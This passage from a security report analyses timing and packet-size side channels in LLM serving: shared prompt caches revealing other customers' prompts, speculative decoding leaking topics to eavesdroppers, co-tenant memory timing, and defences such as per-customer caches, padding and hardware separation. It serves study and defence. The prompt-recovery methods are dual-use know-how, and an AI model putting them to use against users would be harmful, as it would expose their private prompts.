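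One possible reason is that LMCache writes in bursts of about 16 milliseconds and pauses in between. In a synthetic test, writing continuously at 50 gigabytes per second gave an AUC of 0.85, while writing in bursts at the same speed gave 0.54. But the bursts also moved far less data overall. When continuous and intermittent writing had the same average rate, the AUCs were 0.57 and 0.54, with only ten measurements for each. The low average rate could therefore explain the result as well as the bursts.

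The choice of server may matter too. The signal was much weaker on the server used for the production test than on the one used for the successful attacks on answer length.

| Machine | Delay from a test program's writes | Main language-model result |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation, one CPU and two GPUs | About 70 to 80 ns | Activity detected, AUC 0.888 |
| Server with two CPUs and six GPUs | 336 to 381 ns | Answer lengths ranked, correlation up to 0.998 |
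| Rented server with four GPUs | 15 to 19 ns | vLLM with LMCache, no signal |

These delays come from different tests and are only roughly comparable, but the test that found no signal from the production program was run on the machine with the smallest delays for an attacker to measure. A further experiment on the rented server found no signal when the victim wrote less than about two gigabytes per second on average. That limit evidently doesn't apply to every machine, because a model on the workstation was detectable at less than one gigabyte per second. Running the same vLLM setup on the two-CPU server would show whether the software or the hardware explains the different results.

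Song and colleagues say they plan to report the problem to hardware and cloud companies. Their paper does not describe a completed disclosure, so there is no vendor response to weigh against their results.

### Putting customers on separate memory controllers

In a server with two CPUs, each CPU normally has its own memory and controllers. Song and colleagues placed the attacker's and victim's data in either the same CPU's memory or different CPUs' memory. When the two shared a controller, the attacker's reads took 336 nanoseconds longer than the normal 845. With separate controllers, the difference was 0.3 nanoseconds. The two sets of 40 measurements did not overlap.

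They then moved the attacker's data to the other CPU's memory and repeated the comparison. The delays were 381 nanoseconds on a shared memory controller and 0.3 nanoseconds on separate ones. This rules out the possibility that one of the victims had been inactive, and makes separation by memory controller the best-supported defence against this attack. The researchers also tested having the victim write to a constant number of pages.

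An operator would have to control where each customer's data goes, as well as which GPU the customer gets. Otherwise, an attacker on one side of the server might reserve memory on the other side and time access to it. Operators already have tools for this kind of control. *Measurement-Driven Diagnosis and Mitigation of Host-CPU Co-location Interference in Single-GPU LLM Serving* (2026) reports tests of a similar arrangement, intended to protect a model's speed, on a server with two CPUs and eight GPUs. The researchers kept the model's server program on the CPU nearest its GPU and confined the competing program to the other CPU.

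Giving each customer separate CPU cores is not enough to isolate them from each other. *Blink* (2026) reserved six cores for vLLM on an H100 server and ran other work on the rest. The model still completed 17.3% fewer requests than it did without the other work, because both programs shared the CPU cache, memory bandwidth and the connection between CPUs. The test measured performance and did not check whether a neighbour could observe the model.

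The main drawback of separating customers this way is that a two-CPU server has only two sides. If an operator rents each of a server's eight GPUs to a different customer, several customers must still share each side, so the operator could separate two groups but not all eight customers. Song and colleagues did not measure how much the restriction would slow workloads or how much memory it would leave unused.

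### Reserving the whole server

The simplest way to avoid neighbours is to rent the entire server. No other customer's program then runs on the machine, which rules out the co-tenant attacks in this and the previous two sections, as well as any that researchers have not yet discovered. The customer doesn't need to know which caches, links or controllers might leak.

The cost of reserving a whole server depends on how much of it the customer would otherwise use. A company that spreads a large model across all eight GPUs already needs the whole machine, so reserving it adds little cost. A customer who needs only one GPU has to pay for seven more or find other work for them. An operator that could have divided each GPU into seven MIG instances loses room for up to 56 small customers. Reserving a server is therefore most practical for large AI services. It would be most expensive for people running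 small or offloaded models, who are the most likely targets of the published attacks.

A server rented by one customer may still run programs from people who don't trust each other. The customer might resell individual GPUs, or let an AI agent run code that its users supply. Those programs could then time one another just as co-tenants do. To get the full protection of renting a whole server, the customer has to keep untrusted code off the machines that run its model.

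Reserving the whole server also doesn't remove its connections to other machines. Some newer systems join 72 GPUs in a rack through NVLink, so separating customers may require dividing the rack's network between them. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* describes how an operator can assign each link to only one customer, but warns that this does not isolate other networks or storage. Shared networks can also leak timing information. Some Intel CPUs let a network card place incoming data directly in the CPU's cache, and researchers have used this feature to time the cache from another machine and detect when someone was typing.

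The operator also remains, as do the service's own users, who can still time its responses.

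## What can a remote customer or eavesdropper learn from response times?

A customer of an AI service can sometimes tell from response times whether someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. Someone watching the encrypted traffic between a user and a service can sometimes guess the topic of their conversation. Neither needs to run a program on the server, so renting a whole machine does not stop them. Researchers have demonstrated both attacks on commercial services, but they found it much harder to recover an unknown prompt than to check whether someone had sent a prompt they already knew. The best scores for guessing topics come mainly from packet sizes, and timing adds little.

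These attacks time the whole service. Its speed depends on how the serving software stores earlier work, queues requests and sends out tokens, all of which happens above the level of the GPU. A high score for a remote attack is therefore not evidence that a co-tenant could learn the same thing by timing the hardware, or vice versa.

### How prompt caching gives away another customer's prompt

Suppose a lawyer sends a chatbot a long contract with a question at the end, and a second customer then sends the same contract with a different question. If the server shares its KV cache between customers, it has to process only the new question, so the first token of the reply arrives sooner. The second customer can compare this delay with the one for a new text of the same length. If the reply to the contract starts much sooner, someone else has probably sent the contract recently.

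The match must begin at the first token because, in the models behind chatbots, a token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it but not on those after it. The results for earlier tokens can therefore be reused when only the ending changes, but no results can be reused when the first word is different.

The attacker also has to act before the server discards the cached text. *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists cache lifetimes of five to ten minutes for OpenAI and hours to days for DeepSeek.

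### An audit of 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025; not the Gu and colleagues who attacked MIG), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether commercial services shared caches in this way. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which no real customer would have sent. They sent a prompt from one account, then used another account to send a prompt with the same first 95% and a new ending. They timed the responses to 250 of these second prompts and to 250 entirely new ones.

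If a provider does no caching, both sets of times come from the same distribution. The researchers checked this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every time *t*, the test compares the share of responses that had arrived by *t* in each set, and it records the largest gap:

*D* = max over *t* of [*F*(repeated prompts, *t*) − *F*(new prompts, *t*)]

The researchers reported caching only if a timing gap that large would occur by chance alone less than once in 100 million tests, and they used a stricter limit when they ran several tests on one service.

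Tests in September and October 2024 detected caching at 8 of 17 providers. Seven of the eight shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI shared the cache of an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, between unrelated customers, but shared GPT-4o mini's cache only within each customer's organisation, as its documentation stated. Anthropic, the eighth provider, also shared its cache only within organisations.

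Response times don't always reveal a cache. Gu, Li and colleagues found no difference in DeepSeek's response times, even though its responses included the amount of stored text the server had reused.

A statistical test on 500 responses can detect a difference that is hard to see in any one of them. For single responses, the researchers calculated average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall), which was about 0.8 for most services, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It stayed fairly steady for prompts longer than about 1,000 tokens but dropped to chance as the shared opening got shorter, so the attack works much better on a long document than on a one-line question.

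After the researchers reported their results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out. The audit does not show what any provider does today, but it would be cheap to repeat, since one of the larger tests cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat models audited.

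### Recovering a prompt the attacker doesn't have

An attacker without a copy of the text would have to reconstruct it one token at a time, trying possible next tokens until one produced a faster response. Gu, Li and colleagues could not make this work on real services, because they could not reliably detect one extra cached token and a single wrong token spoils every later guess. Repeating a measurement is also difficult, because the first attempt puts the attacker's guess into the cache.

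Prior knowledge greatly reduces the number of guesses an attacker must try. Zheng and colleagues attacked several targets, including a medical question-answering application that added the same instructions to every user's question. The attacker knew those instructions and used public datasets to learn which words were likely to come next. The attack recovered the exact name of the disease 62% of the time, but the precise description of symptoms only 13.5% of the time. There are fairly few disease names to guess from, compared with the many ways patients can describe the same symptoms.

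An attacker can reportedly use response times to work out, with 87.13% accuracy, how much of a prompt the server had cached. This is the accuracy of the timing step alone, not the share of prompts recovered.

Some services use semantic caching, which returns a stored answer when a new question has a similar meaning to an old one. The attacker then needs to guess only the meaning of an earlier question. In a legal-advice application with such a cache, the attack's success rate ranged from 43% to 100%, depending on the type of question.

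*InputSnatch*'s headline scores do not include the number of guesses, but another laboratory attack indicates the effort involved. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) reports 99% accuracy at detecting whether the server had cached a token, with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, so 1,000 wrong guesses would produce about three false matches. According to Gu, Li and colleagues, the attack needed an average of more than 200 measurements per recovered token. It also ran without network delays, relied on knowing what kinds of prompt to expect, and cleared the cache between measurements, which an ordinary customer cannot do. They considered it unlikely to threaten real services at the time.

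### How other users' traffic affects the signal

Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured how well response times revealed cached text on a vLLM server that real people were using. With only normal traffic, the AUC was 0.650. The AUC fell to 0.531, barely above chance, when extra requests ran during about 61% of the measuring time, and rose to 0.574 when they ran almost constantly. The signal was least reliable when the number of simultaneous requests kept changing, perhaps because cached and uncached requests then faced different queue lengths.

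The signal also weakened under load when Abu Bakar ran vLLM across two machines. Tests with SGLang were inconclusive.

Heavy use can also push stored text out of the cache before an attacker checks for it. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented PromptPeek, an attack that reconstructs prompts from a shared cache. Abu Bakar reports that PromptPeek recovered less of each prompt with more than about 200 simultaneous users, because the GPU's memory filled up and the server discarded entries sooner.

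An operator can't rely on this noise for protection, because traffic is lighter at some hours. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) lists load as one of four factors that determine signal strength, along with the length of the shared opening, model size and hardware.

### Giving each customer a separate cache

The most direct defence is to let customers reuse only text from their own earlier requests. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), vLLM has supported this since version 0.9 through a request field called `cache_salt`. The server includes the salt, a short string, in the label it gives each block of stored text, so requests with different salts never match, even if their text is identical. The operator still has to make sure each customer has a different salt.

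Keeping customers' caches separate slows responses when their prompts begin with the same long text, as *Mirage* (2026) points out. Gu, Li and colleagues expected the slowdown to be small because unrelated customers rarely send the same long text. That may be true of a general chatbot, but an application that puts the same instructions before every question would have to process them again for each user.

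*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) describes SafeKV, a system that separates only text it judges sensitive. On a 235-billion-parameter model, SafeKV cut the extra wait for the first token from 50.41% to 11.74%, according to Abu Bakar, and processed up to 2.66 times as much work as a fully separated cache. Its protection depends on recognising sensitive text, and it stopped more than 94% of attacks on average, so some still worked.

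*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* recommends the simpler change of reusing stored text only in blocks of several tokens. An attacker must then guess a whole block correctly before seeing any speed-up. With 1,000 plausible choices for each token, a two-token block would have up to a million combinations. The change doesn't protect a document that the attacker already has.

Separate caches also fail if the provider cannot tell customers apart, which can happen when a company that resells access to a model sends all its customers' requests through one account. According to a summary by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, the study *KeyPooling* found cache reuse between customers in five such arrangements. The researchers set these up deliberately, so the result does not show how common such arrangements are.

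Customers can still learn about the provider's model from their own cache. Gu, Li and colleagues timed prompts with the same opening and different endings, and inferred that OpenAI's embedding model processes text strictly from left to right, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

### Why predictable text arrives faster

An eavesdropper can record when each encrypted packet of an answer arrives, but cannot send test prompts on the victim's behalf. The eavesdropper can learn more from these arrival times if the service uses speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This is much quicker than having the large model write them one by one. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, so predictable text arrives in groups and faster than surprising text.

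Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, found that some commercial services answered easy requests faster than hard ones, although they could not see which speed-up each provider used. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered both at the same speed, but the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo was twice as fast on the easy ones.

In the simplest attack, a user asked GPT-3.5 for either the first 50 numbers or 50 random numbers. The attacker used timing to identify the request correctly 94.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On Claude 3 Opus, the same attack was right only 60% of the time, because the server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. Using packet sizes to work out how many tokens each packet held raised this to 100%. These tests were very easy, because the attacker knew both possible requests and one answer was far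 more predictable than the other.

A more realistic test used the ChatGPT website, where users asked questions about either medicine or programming. Using both timing and packet sizes, the attack identified the topic 79% of the time for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. It identified which of ten languages the model was writing in with about 50% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

Timing profiles can also go out of date. Carlini and Nasr trained their attack on one day and repeated it for a month. It kept working on Claude, gradually got worse on GPT-4, and suddenly fell to chance on GPT-3.5 near the end of the month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

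An attacker who can add text to the victim's prompt can learn much more. On a test system, Carlini and Nasr hid a secret number in the prompt and looked for yes-or-no questions about it that the large model could answer but the small one could not. The small model always drafted "no", so a delay from the large model rejecting the draft meant that the answer was yes. With the best question, an attacker could tell whether a guess at the first digit was correct about 97% of the time. The attack requires a way to put many questions into a private conversation, such as control of an application that passes the user's text to the model.

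### Timing compared with packet size

Speculative decoding also changes packet sizes, because a server that sends several accepted tokens together produces a larger packet. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) compared the two signals on a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles from the user. The user asked one of 50 known medical questions, so a random guess would be right 2% of the time.

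| Signal | No added load | Simulated heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| Packet sizes | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Arrival times only | 14.4% | 6.4% |

These scores come from a setting where the model's answers varied little. When the answers varied more, the attacker identified the question 24% of the time from packet sizes and 4.8% of the time from arrival times. The attacker had also recorded the exact questions in advance. In tests on three other systems, rewording the questions lowered the score to at most 40%, even on a system where the attack had been almost perfect.

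Packet sizes had already caused a related leak in services that sent one token per packet. Encryption hides the text but adds a nearly constant number of bytes, so an eavesdropper can work out how many characters each token has. In 2024, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel trained a language model to reconstruct sentences from the sequence of token lengths. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that they reconstructed 27% of answers and inferred 53% of topics. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that the researchers had alerted, gives 29% and 55% and describes these as results under ideal conditions.

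Cloudflare reproduced the examples the researchers supplied, but the attack's accuracy varied widely when its engineers tried other prompts and models. They also noted that an eavesdropper cannot check a reconstructed sentence against the real one, so does not know which reconstructions to trust.

### Whisper Leak and rare topics

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried to detect one sensitive topic in encrypted traffic from 28 commercial models. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on packet sizes and arrival times and kept 20 versions of the target question for testing.

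The best classifier had an average precision above 97% on 17 of the models, compared with roughly 50% for guessing. Most of that precision came from packet sizes. On Mistral Large, for example, the best score was 100.0% from sizes alone and 64.3% from timing alone. Timing worked slightly better than sizes on Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 83.4% compared with 78.5%. Google's service sent about 18 tokens at a time, which hides the length of each one.

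Nearly half of the test conversations were about money laundering, a topic that would be extremely rare in real traffic. The researchers therefore projected the results to a stream with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering.

| Target conversations found | Models with a projected precision of 100% | Projected precision on the other models |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 of 28 | 0.1% to 2.3% |
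| 10% | 17 of 28 | 0.1% to 4.0% |
| 20% | 17 of 28 | 0.1% to 1.5% |
| 50% | 8 of 28 | 0.0% to 10.5% |

The sharp divide between 100% and a few per cent comes from the size of the test set. The figures fit a set of about 2,343 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. One false alarm among them would scale to about 4.27 in 10,000. An attacker who found half of the target conversations would then be right 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27), or about 10.5%, of the time, which matches the figure for four of the models. A projected precision of 100% therefore means that the classifier made no false alarms among roughly 2,300 questions, too few to show that it would make none among 10,000. Microsoft also cautions in its blog post about the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), that the amount and variety of its data limit these projections.

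The choice of questions may also have helped the classifiers. All the target questions were about the law, while the unrelated ones covered topics as varied as rainbows and job interviews. The test does not show whether an eavesdropper could tell a question about money laundering from one about tax evasion.

### Padding packets

Providers can hide token lengths by padding each packet with random text that the user's software ignores. Cloudflare did this in 2024 for the models it hosts and for traffic it relays to other providers. After the Whisper Leak researchers contacted providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. The fixes from OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral add random text. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several had not replied by November 2025.

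On Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, padding reduced the classifier's average precision only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft nevertheless considers the remaining risk too small to be practical. The company may be right, because even a slight increase in false alarms can make an attack useless when the topic is rare. McDonald and Bar Or did not publish a projection for padded traffic at 10,000 to one, which would have tested this directly.

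Stronger padding works better but uses more bandwidth. In tests by Wei and colleagues, random padding that made the text in each packet five to eight times as large cut the attack's accuracy almost to chance on two systems, and from 100% to 27% on a third. Padding every packet to the same size cut accuracy to chance but made the text 230 times as large. Total traffic would grow much less, because streamed packets already contain a lot of formatting. At the roughly 150 bytes per token that Carlini and Nasr observed in Claude's packets, the increase would be about eightfold.

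Sending several tokens together uses little extra bandwidth but makes the text appear in jumps. Sending five at a time removed most of the risk on most of the models McDonald and Bar Or tested, but on GPT-4o mini it lowered the attack's score only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Injecting fake packets had a similar effect on that model and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

Padding leaves arrival times unchanged. Hiding them requires a steadier output rate or added delays. Newer research does not show how much the commercial fixes still leak. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) were right 76.7% of the time about which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent, and 97.7% of the time about which of ten models was answering, but this was a closed-world test on models they ran on their own server.

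Users can avoid most of this leak by turning off streaming where the service allows it, which Microsoft recommends for sensitive conversations. The whole answer then arrives at once, so an eavesdropper can see little more than its total size and how long it took.

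## What does a 95% laboratory score imply about an attack on a real service?

A laboratory score of 95% usually means that the attacker guessed correctly 95% of the time when they were already on the victim's machine, the victim was doing something that leaked information, and the recording was usable. On a real service, any of these conditions can fail, so a single attempt is usually less likely to succeed than the score suggests. An attacker who can try many times may still succeed.

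### Four things that have to go right

A co-tenant attack works only if the attacker reaches hardware that the victim also uses, the victim is in a state that leaks, the attacker can separate the victim's activity from everything else in the trace, and the final guess is correct. The chance of success is the product of four probabilities:

P(success) = P(shared) × P(leaking | shared) × P(separated | shared and leaking) × P(correct | all of these)

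The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability covers only the cases in which the earlier steps worked. A classifier's score normally measures only P(correct), but Fu and colleagues' score already counts missing guesses as errors, so a further penalty for bad recordings would count those failures twice.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of landing on the victim's hardware, a 30% chance that the victim is then leaking, a 67% chance of telling one of the victim's requests from the next, and a 90% chance of guessing correctly. An attempt would succeed about 1.8% of the time (0.10 × 0.30 × 0.67 × 0.90). The 67% is the share of runs in which Song and colleagues could separate requests, and the other figures are invented.

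A perfect classifier would raise this attacker's overall chance of success only to 2.0%, while guaranteed access to the victim's hardware would raise it to 18%. For co-tenant attacks, evidence about how cloud providers assign customers to hardware can therefore matter far more than a few extra points of accuracy.

Repetition also helps the attacker. Fifty independent attempts would succeed at least once about 60% of the time, because 1 − (1 − 0.018)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.60. But attempts often aren't independent, meaning that one failure makes others more likely. The 30% in the example could mean that every victim leaks 30% of the time, or that 30% of victims always leak and the rest, such as those that rent a whole server, never do. In the second case, fifty attempts on one victim would succeed at least once only about 29% of the time, and no number of attempts could raise the chance above 30%.

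### Getting onto the victim's machine

Studies of ordinary cloud computing suggest that an attacker can often cheaply run a program on the same machine as a victim's. In *Everywhere All at Once*, Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024) studied Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs on demand and chooses a machine for each copy. When demand for a program jumps, Cloud Run spreads new copies over many machines, so the researchers triggered such jumps deliberately. In all three US data centres they tested, their copies always shared a machine with at least one of the victim's. They reached 61% to 100% of the victim's copies, depending on the data centre and the victim's account. Their programs occupied 904 machines at once, at an estimated cost of $23. Google classed the finding as an abuse risk and passed it to its trust and safety team.

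Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Bit of a Close Talker*, got a similar result on Azure Functions, Microsoft's equivalent service. They deployed 64 attacking programs, which spread to 230 machines on average. In each of the five trials, at least one program shared a machine with the victim. The experiments cost less than $25 in total.

In both studies, the researchers owned the victim's account as well as the attacker's. They could run a program from each account that identified the machine it was on, so they knew when the two shared a machine. A real victim would not run such a program, so an attacker would need another way to recognise the victim's machine.

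*A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds* (Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) tested one such method on a web application in Amazon's cloud. The attacker put a heavy load on its own machine's memory while sending ordinary requests to the victim's website. When the attacker and the website shared a machine, the average response time rose from 4.66 to 10.6 milliseconds. The method stopped working when the website ran on nine servers, because most requests then went to machines the attacker wasn't on. A load on host memory might also slow a language model too little to detect if the model spends most of its time computing on a GPU.

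Varadarajan and colleagues compared real clouds with one that places customers at random. If a victim has *v* copies on *v* of a cloud's *N* machines, and the attacker launches *a* copies, the chance that at least one lands beside the victim is:

1 − (1 − *v*/*N*)^*a*

With 1,000 machines and one copy of the victim, an attacker would need about 105 launches to reach the 10% chance in the example above. If the victim had 20 copies, six launches would be enough. A popular service that runs many copies is therefore easier to find, although each copy handles only part of its traffic.

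The formula gives an attacker a 33% chance of sharing a machine with the victim when each runs 20 copies, but real placement was far from random. On Amazon's cloud, the two never shared a machine when they launched at the same moment, but they did in 88% of runs when the attacker waited five minutes. On Azure, ten attacking copies succeeded almost twice as often as thirty. Repeating a badly timed launch may therefore fail every time, but an attacker who has learned how the cloud places copies may succeed on almost every try. The measurements date from late 2014 and early 2015, so the percentages probably no longer hold.

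An attacker will not necessarily learn those habits. In simulations by Shao and colleagues, several attack strategies that worked on one placement system never succeeded on another, however many programs the attacker launched. Operators can also change the placement rules. The researchers simulated a system that puts each customer's new programs on machines that customer already uses, and otherwise on the machine with the fewest customers. This reduced the success rate from 49.5% to 5.6% with five attacking accounts, and from 100% to 30.6% with fifty.

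All of this evidence comes from CPUs. GPU machines cost much more to rent, so spreading copies over hundreds of them would be expensive. But a cloud region may also have far fewer of them, so the attacker would have fewer to search. Determining which effect is larger would require a co-location study on rented GPU servers.

### Where strangers share a GPU

Several cloud companies rent out parts of a GPU. Microsoft offers virtual machines with as little as one-sixth of an NVIDIA A10 and recommends them for graphics applications and virtual desktops. Microsoft's *Choose the right size for your workload* describes the division between customers as a "strong, hardware-backed security boundary". Jin and colleagues modelled their laboratory set-up on these virtual machines, and their translation-cache attack crossed that kind of boundary.

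Jin and colleagues also name Vultr, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud as sellers of shared GPUs. Microsoft's shared GPUs were available in 48 regions in 2025, up from five in 2022, which they take as a sign of strong demand. Sharing a GPU with a stranger is therefore an ordinary commercial arrangement. But the number of regions doesn't show how many of these customers run AI models. A one-sixth share also has only four gibibytes of memory, enough for a small, compressed language model. Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker is already on the victim's GPU, so their 91% accuracy doesn't account for the chance of getting onto that GPU.

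Many customers of a language model service also share one GPU, but they can time only the model's responses, so the scores of co-tenant attacks don't apply to them.

The provider itself may still share infrastructure with other tenants. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write in *CloakLM* that model providers commonly rent GPUs in data centres that someone else owns. The provider controls the virtual machine or all the software on the server, while the cloud company controls the surrounding hardware and network. Other tenants share network segments and racks with the provider and, in some configurations, the same physical machines. Jain, Go and Mahajan describe the industry in general terms to support their case for a defence, and they did not measure how often each arrangement occurs.

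Some kinds of GPU sharing are unlikely for the largest models because of their size. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the model would fill one server and part of another. An attacker's chance of reaching shared hardware is probably close to zero for the biggest commercial models and much higher for a small model on a rented fraction of a GPU, so a single figure can't describe all AI services.

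An attacker on the right machine may still find the victim in a state that doesn't leak. Gu and colleagues assumed a victim that handles one request at a time, and Song and colleagues needed one that writes steadily to host memory. Commercial services usually batch requests and try to keep a model's working data on the GPU. For a busy service, the invented 30% chance of finding the victim in a leaking state may therefore be too high.

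### When most workloads are not the target

In the example of fifty attempts, the attacker would run on the victim's hardware only about five times. If the attacker can't tell which five, most of the recordings will be of someone else, and a classifier will produce guesses about those too.

How often an alarm is right depends on the base rate, which is how common the target is among everything the attacker observes. If *r* is the recall, *f* the share of other workloads that cause a false alarm, and *b* the base rate, then:

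share of alarms that are right = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose a classifier finds 94% of targets, which is close to the F1 score that Gu and colleagues reported for identifying language models, and raises a false alarm on 1% of everything else. The false-alarm rate is an assumption. Among 100,000 workloads, the results would be:

| How common the target is | Targets found | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
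|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 4,700 | 950 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 940 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94 | 999 | 8.6% |

The classifier has the same error rates in every row. As the target becomes rarer, correct alarms fall sharply, while false alarms hardly change.

A closed-world test with 20 equally common candidates corresponds to the top row, but it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate needed for the calculation. If 94% of guesses are right and the errors are spread evenly over the 19 wrong names, each name wrongly receives about 0.3% of the other candidates' traces. That rate excludes models outside the list. If the classifier spread those models evenly over the 20 names, 5% of them would cause a false alarm for any particular target. If the target were as rare as one in 1,000, only 1.8% of alarms would then be right.

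Research on identifying websites, such as Jin and colleagues' test on 100 well-known sites, faces the same objection. Cook and colleagues included 5,000 other sites, but only a third of the recordings came from them. If two thirds of a person's visits were to sensitive sites, as in that test, a classifier with 94% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would be right in 99.5% of its alarms. If one visit in 100 were to a sensitive site, it would be right in about half. Adding unfamiliar sites to a test makes the false-alarm rate more believable, but the reader still has to supply a realistic base rate. McDonald and Bar Or's projection for rare conversation topics is one of the few published attempts to do so.

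An attacker can partly avoid this problem by raising the threshold for an alarm. Suppose a stricter classifier found only half of the targets but raised false alarms on just one in 10,000 non-target workloads. Even if only one workload in 1,000 were a target, 83% of the alarms would be correct. An attacker looking for any vulnerable victim might accept missing half of the targets, but one after a particular company might not.

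### What a small test can show

Song and colleagues' six successes in nine runs at separating requests leave a lot of uncertainty. A common way to express it is a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated studies. For an observed rate *p* in *n* trials, the Wilson interval is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

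For six successes in nine, this gives roughly 35% to 88%, so the attack might fail on most runs or succeed on almost nine in ten. In the invented example, using 67% gives a 60% chance of success after fifty attempts, while using the ends of this range gives 38% and 70%.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. The researchers chose three models and ran the attack three times on each, for nine runs on one server. The attack might have failed every time on a different model, and no formula can determine from these data whether it would have.

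A perfect result is uncertain too. Shao and colleagues' five successes in five trials on Azure are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%. For a long series of *n* trials without an error, the "rule of three" puts the upper limit for the true error rate at about 3/*n*. Song and colleagues sent 512 bits over their covert channel without an error and used this rule to put the error rate below about 0.6%. In three later transmissions of 200 bits each at the same speed, 1% to 2% of the bits were wrong. The rule works only if the conditions stay the same, and the later errors suggest they did not.

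By the same rule, researchers would have to test an attacker's classifier on about 30,000 recordings of other workloads, and find no false alarms, to support a false-alarm rate below one in 10,000. Gu and colleagues used 6,000 recordings in their model-identification experiment, all from the 20 candidate models.

A large test reduces sampling error, but it doesn't show whether the score would hold under other conditions. Jin and colleagues tested their website attack on 2,000 visits, so the confidence interval around their 91% score is only about 90% to 92%, if the visits are independent. That range applies to the 100 sites they tested, in one browser, on their own server, with no third customer on the GPU.

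### What a correct guess is worth

An attack's probability of success does not measure the damage it would do. Many companies announce which model they use, so an attacker who spends weeks identifying it from timing may learn only information the company has already published. Identifying the model is more useful to the attacker if the company has kept it secret, or if the attacker knows of a weakness in that particular model.

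An attacker usually learns little from the length of an answer alone. The length can be sensitive when it reveals a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the model refused a request. Even then, Song and colleagues' attacker learns only that a neighbour sent something the model treated as forbidden. The attacker doesn't see the request and may not know who the neighbour is. If the neighbour is a service with thousands of users, the refused request could have come from any of them.

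An attack that recovers prompts can matter more than one with a much higher success rate, because a prompt can contain a contract, a diagnosis or a password. For most patients, the attack by Zheng and colleagues, which recovered the precise description of a patient's symptoms 13.5% of the time, is more worrying than the one by Gu and colleagues, which could count the tokens in an answer 97.4% of the time.

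None of the co-tenant timing attacks on AI models described so far recovered a trained model's weights, which are among the most valuable things a provider could lose. Jain and colleagues note that for many providers the trained model is the entire product, and that a competitor who obtained it could run it at negligible extra cost. But the attacks that motivate their defence read memory or the traffic between CPU and GPU directly.

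Size is one obstacle to copying a model. A model with seven billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, contains 112 billion bits. At 12 bits per second, copying it would take almost 300 years, while copying a 256-bit secret key would take about 21 seconds. Even Gu and colleagues' covert channel, which needs a cooperating sender, would take more than two years to transmit the model at peak capacity.

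A reader can compare risks by multiplying the chance of success by the harm and the number of people exposed. A 1.8% chance that an attacker learns a model's name would hardly justify renting a whole server rather than sharing one, but the same chance of exposing hospital prompts might, especially if the attacker can try again every day.

### Why a laboratory score can understate the risk

A laboratory score measures an attack as it stood at publication. Later attackers may do better, and experience with CPUs shows that obstacles to an attack can disappear quickly.

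Cloud companies had reason to doubt that attackers could spy on a customer through a CPU's shared cache, because the technique needs careful preparation and other customers constantly disturb the cache. Amazon ruled out one well-known form of the attack as impractical in its security documentation. In *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) at first found these doubts justified. The best existing methods took 10 to 24 times as long on Google Cloud Run as on a quiet laboratory machine. Preparing to watch the whole cache would have taken at least 14.6 hours, while programs on Cloud Run often stay on one machine for only minutes.

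The researchers then developed faster methods, which cut the preparation to 2.4 minutes. Their complete attack recovered a median of 81% of the bits of the one-time secret numbers used in digital signatures, in 19 seconds on average once attacker and victim were on the same machine. The victim was the researchers' own and ran signature software with a known weakness. Together with the co-location results from *Everywhere All at Once*, these measurements cover nearly every step of an attack on a live service, and several of the measured probabilities were high. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2025) report in *From Colocation to Exfiltration* that cloud vendors are still sceptical about both co-location and noise.

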